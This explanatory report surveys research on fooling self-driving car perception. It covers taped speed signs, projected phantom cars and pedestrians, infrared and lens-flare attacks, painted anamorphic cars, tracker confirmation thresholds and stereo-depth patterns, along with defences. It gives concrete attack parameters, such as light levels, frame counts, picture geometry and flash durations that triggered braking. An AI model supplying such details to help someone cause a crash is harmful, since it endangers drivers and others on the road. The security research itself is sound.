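The best-known case of a changed label is an altered speed sign, which involves no phantom object. Researchers at the security company McAfee designed stickers against their own classifier and tried them on 2016 Teslas with a camera from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. The camera reported a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers gradually reduced the stickers to one short strip of black tape, which still worked, and the car's cruise control began accelerating towards 85 before the driver braked. This black-box attack changed only the label of a real sign, which shows that an attack can be dangerous without adding an object. Mobileye replied that such a change can fool human drivers too, according to Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*. If so, the tape worked more by making the 3 look like an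 8 than by acting as an adversarial pattern. In very limited tests, a 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera was not fooled.

A life-size photograph of a car, placed in a traffic lane, would make an object appear without any adversarial pattern. A person would also label the picture a car, and it covers about as many pixels as a real car at the same distance. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues got a Tesla to report a projected picture of a car as a real one. This looks like the simpler method for an attacker who wants a vehicle to appear rather than a sign.

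The stop sign on a T-shirt is also a picture, but the evidence is less clear. Jason Carr, an Arizona resident, stood near the edge of a road in such a shirt, and Waymo robotaxis stopped until he walked away or hid it. Commenters objected that the cars were stopping for a pedestrian. CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks* reports that when Carr repeated the test from the footpath, the cars stopped in three of four attempts. The cars drove on when he hid the shirt, which suggests they were responding to the sign, but four attempts are too few to rule out that they were stopping for him.

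Billboards can do the same without an attacker. Business Insider describes a Tesla that always came to a full stop at one spot because a billboard there pictured a stop sign. Another Tesla slowed for a Burger King sign before carrying on, but that was an ordinary recognition error because the sign didn't show a stop sign.

In 2021 a Tesla driving at about 80 mph displayed a continuous stream of traffic lights that appeared to fly out of the lorry ahead, but the car did not brake. The lorry was carrying real traffic lights, switched off, according to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*. The detector correctly identified each one. The phantoms arose afterwards, probably because the software treated traffic lights as stationary and left each one behind on the road.

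### Is it an error to report a pictured car?

After researchers used a projector to show a false speed sign to one of Mobileye's warning systems, the company's executives insisted there was no exploit, vulnerability or flaw, according to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*. The system had received an image of a street sign and reported a street sign. Some training data supports this view. In Open Images, a large public collection of labelled photographs, annotators draw boxes around drawings and cartoons of objects as well as real ones. Google's *Subset with Bounding Boxes (600 classes)* describes a flag that marks each such box as a depiction. A developer who ignores the flag trains the detector to report pictures of objects as well as real objects.

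Nassi and colleagues agree that phantoms are not bugs in the usual sense, but they see a fundamental flaw in models that have not been trained to tell real objects from fake ones. The Ars Technica journalist objected that no human driver would have accepted the projected sign.

The two sides largely agree about what the detector does, but they are judging different parts of the car. A detector that reports a car in a photograph of a car is working correctly, but the same report is an error in a perception stack, which is supposed to list the objects around the vehicle. Mobileye expected semi-autonomous cars to limit the harm by relying on conflicting inputs, such as GPS. For a camera-based check, Nassi and colleagues trained four small networks to judge an object's light, context, surface and depth. Together, the networks caught 99.4 percent of phantoms in tests without rejecting a real object.

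The distinction between changing a label and making an object appear matters most for defence. Adversarial training does not help against a photograph of a car, because the classifier already labels it correctly. An attacker who uses a photograph therefore does not need to attack the classifier. To reject the photograph, the self-driving car needs evidence about whether the object is solid.

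## Putting a false image in front of a moving camera

An attacker who edits an image file controls the exact numbers the model receives, but on a road the attacker controls only some paint, paper or light. The scene then passes through a lens, a sensor and the camera's software before it becomes numbers. The third premise is that the false image still fools the model despite all this. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) lists what can vary: the camera's position and properties, the lighting, objects that block part of the pattern, and bends in the pattern.

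Faint adversarial patterns are the most likely to stop working when photographed. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes an early test in which researchers printed adversarial images and photographed the prints. Images made with a one-step method were more likely to keep fooling the classifier than images refined over many steps, probably because the refinement relied on subtler changes. The camera's automatic exposure also rescales the brightness of the whole picture when the sun comes out, its white balance shifts the colours, and its noise reduction and compression remove fine detail.

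*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that some researchers had concluded that physical attacks were not a realistic threat. That conclusion changed with a method that accounts for disturbances, such as changes in viewing distance and angle, while searching for the pattern.

### Optimising over random views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called their method expectation over transformation. Instead of looking for a change *d* that works in one image, the attacker looks for the *d* that makes this average as large as possible:

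*Eᵣ[log P(t | r(x + d)) − λ · D(r(x + d), r(x))]*

Here *r* is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, and *Eᵣ* is the average over all such transformations. *P* is the probability the classifier gives the target label *t*. *D* measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and *λ* is the weight given to that difference.

In each round, the attacker's program draws a batch of random views (40 for a 3D object), computes the gradient for each and moves *d* in the average direction. Averaging tends to cancel out changes that help in only one view, so the changes that help in most views build up. GRAPHITE uses simulated views for a similar purpose when the attacker can't compute gradients.

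Athalye and colleagues had full access to the classifier and made flat images that it mislabelled as they intended in 96.4 percent of random views. They also 3D-printed a turtle, which the classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs, and a baseball, which it labelled "espresso" in 59 of 100.

A change that works from a wider range of views generally has to be larger, which makes it easier to notice. The average change per pixel was about a hundred times larger for the simulated 3D objects than for the flat images. To cope with printing errors, Athalye and colleagues allowed for each colour channel being off by up to 0.15, which is three times the change that Ilyas and colleagues allowed in their digital attack.

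The method also doesn't guarantee that an attack will work outside the chosen range. The simulated camera distance for the turtle varied by only a fifth, but a pattern that has to work from 100 metres down to 20 grows fivefold in the image.

A phantom object can fool the software without being subtle, but a driver or passer-by may notice a bold pattern beside the road and report it.

### How few pixels a distant object gets

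The formula from the first section, *w = fW/Z*, gives the width in pixels of a pattern in the image the model receives. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide covers 2,000 × 1.8 / 100 = 36 pixels at 100 metres and 72 pixels at 50 metres. The table also includes a 60-centimetre poster, the size that Zhao et al. and Ma et al. printed.

| Distance | Width of a car | Width of a 60 cm poster | Width covered by one pixel |
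|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 36 pixels | 12 pixels | 5 cm |
| 50 m | 72 pixels | 24 pixels | 2.5 cm |
| 20 m | 180 pixels | 60 pixels | 1 cm |

At 100 metres, any detail much finer than 5 centimetres blends into its surroundings. Many detectors also shrink the image before they process it, and halving it doubles that limit to 10 centimetres. (A longer lens has the opposite effect.)

Faint changes are also less effective at this distance because they add up over fewer pixel values. In the earlier illustration, the attacker moved 268,203 values by 0.007 each to raise a score. A car 36 pixels wide and 30 high has only 3,240 values. Each would have to move by 0.58, more than half its range, to raise the score as much. A pattern for highway distances therefore has to be large, coarse and high in contrast.

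In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) report that the smallest sign their classifier could still label correctly was 18 by 18 pixels. With the lens above, a 60-centimetre sign reaches that size at 67 metres, about 2.2 seconds before a car travelling at 30 metres per second passes it. The posters tested so far leave less time, because Ma and colleagues filmed theirs from at most 30 metres, which the same car covers in one second.

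At closer range, motion blur becomes the main problem. A sign 3 metres to the side of the camera's path moves across the image at *fXv/Z²* pixels per second, where *X* is the sideways distance and *v* is the car's speed. At 20 metres that is 450 pixels per second, so an exposure of a hundredth of a second smears the pattern over 4.5 pixels. At 50 metres the smear is less than one pixel. An object straight ahead hardly smears, except from vibration.

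### Print and visible light

A printed pattern reflects a fixed share of the light that falls on it, so it keeps its contrast in sunshine, except for glare. It needs no power or aiming, and it works on every car that passes. But it cannot change once printed, while the camera's view of it keeps changing. Zhang and colleagues note that this makes precise and continuous errors hard to produce when the car is moving and the pattern is far away. They think optimising over transformations proves that such attacks are possible, though still difficult.

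A projector can show its image to one car and then switch off, leaving nothing behind, but the image has to compete with daylight. A 3,000-lumen projector covering 4 square metres, enough for a life-size picture of a car from behind, would deliver 750 lumens per square metre, or 750 lux. *GhostImage* reports outdoor light levels of 40,000 lux at noon, 4,000 at dusk and 30 at night. The projector would therefore add 2 percent to the existing light at noon, 19 percent at dusk and 25 times the existing light at night.

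Doubling the light on those 4 square metres at noon would take 160,000 lumens. If the picture is shrunk to fit a 60-centimetre sign, the same 3,000 lumens give about 8,300 lux, which adds only a fifth to the noon light. A projector also can't darken anything. According to *PHANTOM*, the projector tests on Tesla and Mobileye systems by Nassi and colleagues worked only at night.

*GhostImage* shines the projector into the camera instead of onto a wall. Some of the light bounces between the lens elements and appears elsewhere in the picture as a patch of lens flare, and a pattern in the beam shows up inside the patch. When the attacker knew the camera but not the classifier, the false sign received the intended label in 41 percent of attempts at 1 metre and 10 percent at 5 metres, where the pattern had shrunk from 32 by 32 blocks to 2 by 2.

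Full access to the classifier raised the success rates considerably. But when the researchers tried to change the label of real signs outdoors from about 4 metres, they succeeded in 0 percent of attempts at noon, 51 percent at dusk and 43 percent at night. The attacker also has to keep the beam on the lens. A car at 30 metres per second crosses the 5-metre range in a sixth of a second, or five frames.

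### Infrared light

Camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Most cameras have a filter that blocks it, but some car makers leave the filter out so that the camera works better in the dark. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) write that, to the best of their knowledge, the Tesla Model 3 has no such filter. Without the filter, an attacker can shine infrared light on a traffic sign so that the camera records a bright patch while the driver sees an ordinary sign.

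Three research groups have put false images in front of a moving camera, each in a different way. The newest attack, from *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026), uses a spinning row of infrared lights to draw a shape in front of a sign. The attacker can switch the lights on remotely.

| Attack | What the camera sees | Camera in the test | Frames fooled | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
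| Sato and colleagues | a laser spot on the sign | moving at up to 13 km/h | at least 80.5% | night, and 982 lux by day |
| Zimmer and colleagues | a pattern of squares on the sign | moving at up to 30 km/h | 79.8 to 99.4% | about 1,000 lux |
| Kühr and colleagues | a glowing shape over the sign | still, 5 to 20 m away | 0 to 100%, depending on model, shape and distance | indoors and at night |

The "daytime" in these tests is dim. The sign that Sato and colleagues attacked received 982 lux, about a fortieth of the noon light in the *GhostImage* test. Zimmer and colleagues could produce clear patterns up to about 1,100 lux. In their simulations, the success rate for turning other speed limits into the lowest one fell from 92 percent at 2,000 lux to 41 percent at 4,000. The spinning display fails in bright daylight because the camera's exposures become too short to capture the whole shape.

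All three attacks change or hide a sign that is already there. Infrared light can also create false objects, but Sato and colleagues point out that the earlier attack that did so needed a light aimed straight at the camera, which is usually moving. They also found that a stop-sign attack designed on one detector worked only 20 percent of the time on a general-purpose one. They think this suggests that the stage that finds signs may resist infrared light even when the stage that identifies them does not. Someone trying to create a false vehicle would need to fool the first stage.

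A filter would stop these attacks, but the camera would see somewhat less well at night. Sato and colleagues instead proposed looking for the grainy texture of reflected laser light. This method caught 96 percent of their attacks but also raised a false alarm on 6.7 percent of ordinary images, which is a lot for a car that passes hundreds of signs a day.

### Sound and electromagnetic interference

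An attacker can also disturb the camera itself. Sound at the right pitch can disrupt the motion sensor in an image stabiliser, so that the stabiliser moves the lens when it should hold it still and blurs the picture. Electromagnetic interference can corrupt the signal between the image sensor and the processor.

Zhang and colleagues list false detections among the possible effects of sound, but they rate the attack's precision as medium, meaning that the attacker can aim for a particular error, but with considerable uncertainty. They also assume that the system gives the camera more weight than the other sensors. These channels distort the picture. Blur can turn one shape into another, but drawing a recognisable car in a chosen lane requires far more control, and there is little evidence that an attacker can achieve it this way.

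### A car painted on the road

*PHANTOM*, from December 2025, is the closest of these attacks to the original claim, because it makes a vehicle appear on an empty road. The distorted picture, a form of anamorphic art, lies flat on the road, and its shape follows from the camera's height *H*, the distance *d* to the picture's near edge, and the height *h* and width *w* that the false car should seem to have:

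- length along the road: *L = d·h / (H − h)*
- width at the far edge: *w·H / (H − h)*

This is a black-box transfer attack. The researchers started from photographs of real cars, used the detector YOLOv2 to choose the best dimensions, and tested the result on four other detectors in the driving simulator CARLA. They counted a frame as a success only if the detector's confidence exceeded 80 percent.

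The illusion began to work at about 10 metres and, in the main test, fooled the detector in every frame before the car was within 7 metres. *PHANTOM* reports success rates above 90 percent in the best conditions and 60 to 80 percent in worse ones. The average rate between 9 and 3 metres was 71 percent for Faster R-CNN, 54 percent for SSD, 52 percent for YOLOv5 and 27 percent for RetinaNet. Rain lowered the best figure to 56 percent and night to 63 percent.

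The researchers tested speeds from 20 to 50 mph (32 to 80 km/h) and argue that detecting the image this late forces the car into emergency braking, with a risk of being hit from behind. But the late detection also limits the harm. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 10 metres in a third of a second, so even if it braked instantly at 8 m/s², it would slow by only about 10 km/h before it reached the paint.

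The researchers did all of this in simulation. They didn't put the picture on a real road, where tyres and dirt would wear it down, or film it with a real camera. They mention LiDAR and radar only as possible defences.

The formulas also show why the attack is hard to extend to highway distances. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a false car 1 metre high and 1.8 metres wide that starts 8 metres ahead needs a picture 16 metres long and 5.4 metres wide at the far end, which is wider than a lane. The same false car starting 50 metres ahead needs a picture 100 metres long, and one as tall as the camera would need an infinitely long picture.

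An upright picture, such as a life-size photograph of a car, needs no stretching, and daylight does not wash it out. But a panel standing in the lane is a real obstacle, and a self-driving car should brake for it. To create a phantom, the attacker has to put the picture beside or above the road and hope that the software places the pictured car in the lane.

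## Tracking and distance: what a false detection must survive next

The fourth premise is that a false detection persists from frame to frame and that the car estimates a plausible distance for it. But much of the research on tracking is about attacks that hide objects, and the newest work on distance is about real objects.

### Predict, match, confirm, delete

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the most common type of tracker. It repeats four steps for every frame:

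1. It predicts where each tracked object should now be, from the object's last position and speed.
2. It matches the new boxes to the predicted ones, usually by how much they overlap.
3. It corrects each matched track and starts a provisional one for each box left over.
4. It confirms a new track after enough detections, and deletes a track that has gone unmatched for too long.

Most trackers use a Kalman filter to predict an object's position and correct that prediction. If the filter predicts position *p* and the detector measures *m*, the new estimate is *p + K(m − p)*, where *K* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the detector is more reliable. With *K* = 0.4, a box that appears 10 pixels to the right of its predicted position moves the track 4 pixels to the right.

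A phantom therefore needs a steady box. If a box 45 pixels wide and 40 high jumps 30 pixels sideways, its old and new positions share only 600 of the 3,000 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 0.2. A tracker that requires an overlap of 0.3 would treat it as a new object and start counting again.

The thresholds for confirming and deleting a track differ a lot between systems. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation that works out, at 30 frames per second, to 6 consecutive detections to confirm a track and 60 consecutive misses to delete one. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives 4 detections and 6 misses for Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and 3 and 5 for Autoware.AI, an open-source system. At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at a highway speed of 30 metres per second covers one metre per frame, so each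 threshold is also the number of metres the car travels during that many frames.

### Three detections in five frames

Some trackers tolerate gaps. Take a rule that confirms an object after 3 detections in 5 frames. If each frame succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of confirmation is:

*10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵*

Real frames are not independent, because consecutive images show nearly the same view in nearly the same light. If they were perfectly correlated, the attack would succeed on all five frames or fail on all five, and the chance of confirmation would be *p*.

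| Success per frame | Confirmed, independent frames | Confirmed, frames that succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% |

When detection results are correlated from frame to frame, successes and failures both come in runs, which helps an attacker whose pattern rarely works and hurts one whose pattern usually works.

A weak pattern also has more than one chance to be confirmed. If it has a 20 percent chance of being detected in each frame, independently of the others, it has at least a 45 percent chance of being confirmed within 50 frames, because they contain ten separate groups of five. Those 50 frames take less than two seconds.

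Field results show this clustering. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) drove a camera towards a stop sign with a printed pattern meant to hide it from detection. The pattern had no effect from 20 to 12 metres away. It hid the sign in 78 percent of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in every frame between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46 percent of frames within 4 metres.

### Attacks that worked on the detector and failed on the car

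In 2023 Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks that fool a detector also make the whole car drive wrongly. They printed five altered stop signs from earlier research, including designs by Eykholt and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, and filmed each at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They then fed the measured detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers. The most effective sign fooled its detector 71.2 percent of the time, and the five averaged about 45 percent. But none of the signs made the simulated car run the stop line in ten trials at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

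The altered signs failed because they fooled the detectors at the wrong distances. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 20 and 15 metres, one detector still found its altered sign in 90.4 percent of frames, so the track was intact when the car had to brake.

The 71.2 percent figure is also misleadingly high, because it averages nine distance bands, and in the five farthest the detector could not find even an unaltered sign. In the range that mattered for stopping, the success rate was 33.1 percent. Between 20 and 10 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

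Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to account for how a car approaches a sign. At constant speed, the number of frames in which a sign appears about *s* pixels wide is proportional to *1/s²*, so the camera records many more small views than large ones. The team weighted sizes by this distribution, where earlier designers had weighted them equally, and concentrated on distances at which the sign was detectable and the car could still stop. With both changes, the patterns caused violations in about 70 percent of runs on average, far more than with either change alone.

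The original result of zero violations depended partly on the settings. In another test at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues limited braking to a gentle 3.4 m/s². One of the original signs caused violations in 20 percent of those runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50 percent with Autoware.AI's. At 6 m/s² it caused none with either. An older T-shirt pattern that hides a pedestrian led to collisions in about 47 percent of simulated runs before the redesign and 82 percent after it. The study is therefore poor evidence that trackers stop attacks in general, but it confirms that per-frame success rates poorly predict what the car does.

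### Hiding is a different problem from appearing

A phantom car might work even though the stop signs failed. The attacker only needs enough detections to confirm a track, and the tracker then maintains it through missed detections. To hide an object, an attacker has to suppress it until the tracker deletes it, and one stray detection restarts the count of missed frames.

The 6-frame and 60-frame thresholds make creating a phantom object much easier than hiding a real one. Ma and colleagues' disguised signs worked in 83.3 percent of frames, filmed from up to 30 metres away. A car at 30 metres per second covers that distance in 30 frames. If the frames were independent, the signs would have about a 97 percent chance of producing at least one run of six successes. A hiding attack with the same success rate would have about a 1 in 58,000 chance of succeeding in all of a given 60 frames. Apollo's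 thresholds of 4 and 6 make the two tasks much closer in difficulty.

Jia and colleagues wrote in 2019 that directly creating a track for a fake object was highly difficult. But their best-known figure, that an attack must succeed in more than 98 percent of frames to affect tracking, is based on the 60 frames needed to delete an object and doesn't apply to the 6 needed to create one. Some production cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it, and *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) proves that this makes hiding a real sign at least as hard as making a fake one appear.

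Appearing has difficulties of its own, because the phantom needs a believable position and speed as well as a label.

Defences against attacks that hide objects don't necessarily work against phantom objects either. When a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, Wu and colleagues' system runs up to ten randomly varied detectors to look for it again. They state that it does not address fabricated objects. Sudden appearance would be a less reliable sign of an attack, since a real car can come into view just as abruptly from behind a lorry.

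### Taking over an existing track

An attacker can avoid the confirmation step by taking over the track of a real object. Jia and colleagues designed a pattern that erases a vehicle's true box and produces another shifted slightly to the side. The tracker matches the shifted box to the existing track and computes a false sideways speed. Once the pattern stops working, the true box may be too far from the predicted position to match. The track then keeps drifting until the tracker deletes it, which takes two seconds at the recommended setting.

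With such a pattern, a parked car could seem to pull out into the road. In tests on 20 clips of real driving video, the attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average and nearly always succeeded with three. Attacks that only erased the box succeeded at most 25 percent of the time. But Jia and colleagues altered the video digitally and had full access to the detector, so their result shows that the tracker has a weakness but doesn't show that a printed pattern could exploit it on the road.

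### Tests with moving hardware

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's reaction changes what its camera sees next, which a recorded video can't reproduce. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* reports such tests on small robots. Each trial had 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds of attack. Projected false lane lines deflected the steering by an average of 0.274 on the robot's steering scale, compared with 0.018 in normal driving. That is about the same as the 0.272 from a one-step gradient attack, which required full access to the network and its input.

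The robots' network turned each image directly into a point to steer towards. It had no object tracker, so a false lane line could affect the steering from the first frame. The robots also moved at only 1 to 2 metres per second and had a single camera.

Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, tested a small indoor car that had to stop at a stop sign. It stopped correctly all 30 times without an attack, but only 5 times out of 30 when an adversarial patch covered the sign. The attack succeeded in 50 percent of trials when it lasted half a second, 90 percent at one second and 100 percent at three.

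Coverage mattered even more. A patch over 30 or 60 percent of the sign never prevented a stop, because the car still detected the sign occasionally and needed only a few detections to stop. The successful patches covered at least 90 percent, and a blank sheet of paper that size would probably hide a sign too. The trials are therefore better evidence of how a car handles lost detections than of how adversarial patterns affect it.

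Wu and colleagues also report a test on a full-size vehicle at 20 km/h, in which a printed pattern hid a stop sign in 76 percent of recorded frames. They ran the closed-loop test in simulation, where the car began to stop after three detections, two of them consecutive. At 40 km/h, an undefended car missed more than half of its stops even when the pattern was weakened.

None of these hardware tests made a vehicle appear, so the evidence that a phantom vehicle can get through a tracker comes mostly from calculations, though these favour the attacker.

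### How one camera estimates distance

After confirming a track, the car must still estimate the object's distance, and a single camera provides three main cues. The first is the object's size in the image (*Z = fW/w*, as in the first section).

The point where an object meets the road gives another estimate of its distance. If a camera with a focal length of *f* pixels is at height *H* above a flat road, a point on the road at distance *Z* appears *fH/Z* pixels below the horizon. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres up, the tyres of a car ahead are 60 pixels below the horizon at 50 metres and 30 pixels below at 100 metres. If the nose of the camera's car dips by a tenth of a degree, the horizon shifts by 3.5 pixels, and the estimate at 100 metres is off by more than 10 metres unless the software corrects for it.

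The third cue is the object's growth in the image. Its width in the image divided by the rate at which that width grows equals *Z/v*, the time until contact at distance *Z* and closing speed *v*. The software can compute this without knowing the object's real size or distance, but it can't work out either from growth alone.

Neural networks learn a mixture of such cues, and flat pictures can mislead them. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) introduces a test set of 26 scenes with flat patterns that look like holes in walls or floors, or like transparent surfaces. These patterns easily fool methods that use one camera.

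### A half-size picture of a car

Suppose a half-size picture of a car, 0.9 metres wide, stands 50 metres ahead of a self-driving car travelling at 30 metres per second. In the camera image, the picture is 36 pixels wide, the same as a full-size car at 100 metres. If the software assumes the picture is a car of normal width, every distance it computes to it will be twice the real one.

| Time | Distance to the picture | Width in the image | Distance if it were a full-size car |
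|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m | 36 pixels | 100 m |
| 0.5 s | 35 m | 51 pixels | 70 m |
| 1 s | 20 m | 90 pixels | 40 m |

The picture, 50 metres away and closing at 30 metres per second, looks like a full-size car 100 metres away and closing at 60 metres per second. The tracker can't tell them apart by how fast the image grows, because the time to contact is 1.67 seconds in both cases (50/30 and 100/60).

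The implied closing speed of 60 metres per second should raise suspicion. The self-driving car is travelling at 30 metres per second, so the phantom must be coming towards it at the other 30, or 108 km/h. If the picture shows the back of a car, that car would have to be reversing at that speed. If it shows the front, the track is plausible on a two-lane road but not on a divided highway, where a map would show that all traffic in the lane moves the same way.

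Several other checks could expose the picture:

- The bottom of a picture that stands on the road is 60 pixels below the horizon, which implies 50 metres and contradicts the 100 metres from its size. An attacker could make the two agree by raising the picture off the ground.
- If the software treats the object as stationary, the time to contact and the car's own speed put it at 50 metres. A car that covers 36 pixels there would be only 0.9 metres wide.
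- The distance to a stationary object should fall by one metre per frame at this speed, but here it falls by two. Tsai and colleagues used a rule of this kind when training their distance-correction system. It can't reject every object that breaks it, because real oncoming traffic does too.
- The panel's edges and supports may be visible, and the picture may not fit the lighting around it. The four small networks by Nassi and colleagues looked for clues of this sort.

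A LiDAR would measure the 50 metres directly.

The doubling also applies sideways, so a half-size picture 4 metres to the side of the camera's path looks like a full-size car 8 metres to the side. Shrinking a roadside picture therefore moves the phantom farther from the lane. A life-size picture avoids the contradictions in size and speed, but the software should then place it where it stands, like a car parked on the verge. Correct distance estimation, even with one camera, is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants a phantom in the lane without putting a panel there.

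### What a second camera adds

Two cameras mounted side by side see the same object at slightly different places in their images. The shift is *fB/Z* pixels, where *B* is the distance between the cameras. With cameras 30 centimetres apart and the same lens, an object at 50 metres shifts by 12 pixels and one at 100 metres by 6. The half-size picture would shift by 12, which places it at its true distance of 50 metres whatever it depicts. The estimate is less precise for distant objects. At 100 metres, measuring the shift as one pixel too small gives an estimate of 120 metres.

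This method, called stereo vision, can misjudge the distance to a repeating pattern. To find the shift, the software takes a small patch of the left image and looks for the best match along the same row of the right image. A pattern that repeats every few pixels has several good matches. If the correct shift is 12 pixels and the pattern repeats every 3, shifts of 9 and 15 pixels match almost as well, and they correspond to distances of 67 and 40 metres.

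Repetition alone doesn't always work. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a simple repeated patch 7 metres away was estimated to be 7.1 metres away. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) tested leading one-camera, two-camera and multi-view methods on flat images that look three-dimensional, and found that such images can also fool stereo systems.

### Stripes that move a real object

In *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues used simple repeating patterns to control the measured distance of real obstacles. On one commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They trace the flaw to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated. Two widely used matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo with LiDAR all had the flaw.

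University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving scenario in which the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of it seemed closer than it was. In a test with a real vehicle, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving framework. In simulation, the attack was feasible at speeds of up to 40 km/h, well below highway speed.

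Half a second is 15 frames at 30 frames per second, enough to satisfy any of the confirmation rules above. A sudden change in distance can also distort the estimated speed. If an obstacle seems to come 12 metres closer within half a second, a tracker that follows the measurements would add 24 metres per second to its estimate of the closing speed, which could make an ordinary gap look like an emergency.

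This attack needs no adversarial machine learning and no wrong label from a classifier. It changes where an existing object appears to be rather than creating one, so it supports the claim about phantom vehicles only indirectly. The same error can arise without an attacker, for instance from the regular slats of a fence. Existing defences failed to stop the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a new defence that measures how similar the competing matches are and suppresses depths that the software can't determine reliably.

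Textures can also hide real objects from stereo vision. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes an optimised texture that makes an object blend into the background, which led a full perception stack to miss obstacles.

Stereo vision can also report an obstacle where there is none. *DoubleStar* (2021) shone strong lights at a pair of cameras, producing bright spots and lens flare. The matching software treated different spots in the two images as the same object and calculated that it was close by. As with *GhostImage*, the attacker has to keep the light aimed at moving lenses. The false obstacle has a distance but no label, so it would matter mainly to software that brakes for solid objects it can't identify.

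## Tests on production cars

Testers can check whether a production car accepts a phantom object by buying or renting the car, putting a false object in front of it and watching how it responds. They see only the display and the car's movements, so they usually can't tell which stage let the object through. But the test covers the whole system from the camera to the brakes, including whatever tracker, distance estimate and checks the maker has installed. The calculations in the last section relied on guesses about those parts.

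Most of these tests involve road signs. The few that put a fake person or vehicle in front of a car are among the oldest.

### Pictures from a projector

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel first tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera that shows the speed limit and warns the driver but doesn't steer or brake. In *MobilBye* (2019), they drove a Renault with this device through a city while a drone projected a picture of a 90 km/h sign. The device displayed 90 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit.

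They also projected numbers that don't appear on ordinary signs. The device ignored 27 and 43, but it read 69 as 60, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. It seems to have compared each picture with a fixed set of signs and accepted the best match if it was close enough. Such a check can reject some invalid numbers, but it accepts a correctly drawn 90 whether it is painted or projected.

Nassi and colleagues then tested a Tesla Model X with Hardware 2.5, Tesla's driver-assistance computer at the time. The car had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. At night, they projected a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The Tesla displayed a person and automatically slowed to 14 mph (23 km/h). Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* (2020) describes the car as stopping for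 a phantom pedestrian, but its measured speed fell by only 4 mph.

The Tesla detected a projected car as a real one. This result is the closest match to the claim about phantom vehicles, but it covers only detection and includes no braking figure.

False lane lines had the most alarming effect. According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, they led the Tesla towards the lane for oncoming traffic, and the driver then braked and took over. In Ben-Gurion University's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, the journalist thought the car had mostly reacted reasonably and the driver had intervened exactly as one should in a car that requires supervision. That is fair for a Level 2 system, but a driverless car that followed the same lines would have nobody to correct it.

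The equipment was cheap, and one of the projectors produced only 100 lumens. Spread over a square metre, that light would be about three times as bright as the existing light on a road at night, but too faint to see in daylight.

None of these pictures was an adversarial example. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* says the researchers used unmodified images and didn't need to know how the software worked. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a production car once accepted flat pictures as objects, but they don't provide any evidence that an attack on an image classifier would have had the same effect.

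### How long the picture has to last

Nassi and colleagues also measured how briefly a false sign could appear and still register. They placed a screen two metres in front of the Tesla and showed it videos in which a stop sign flashed up for between one frame and 24 frames, at 24 frames per second. The car detected every flash that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or about ten frames. The Mobileye device needed about 125 milliseconds. (The summary on the project's website gives 125 milliseconds for the Tesla, but both Kaspersky and Ben-Gurion University assign that figure to the Mobileye.)

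These thresholds probably come from the tracker's confirmation step. At 30 frames per second, 125 milliseconds is about 4 frames, which matches the 4 detections that Apollo needs to confirm a track. At the same rate, 416 milliseconds is about 12 frames, twice the 6 in the recommendation that Jia and colleagues cited. A car at 30 metres per second travels just under 4 metres in the shorter time and 12.5 metres in the longer one. Confirmation rules therefore do little against a picture that the detector recognises every time, because they are meant to remove errors that last a frame or two.

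In another test, published in October 2020, the team inserted a stop sign for 500 milliseconds into the corner of a fast-food advertisement. They played the advertisement on a television beside a second Tesla, a Model X with the newer Hardware 3, which was driving on Autopilot on a closed campus road. The car stopped in the middle of the road. An attacker who broke into a digital billboard could do the same remotely, and the stop sign would be gone before anyone looked for it. The researchers knew of no such attack outside their own tests.

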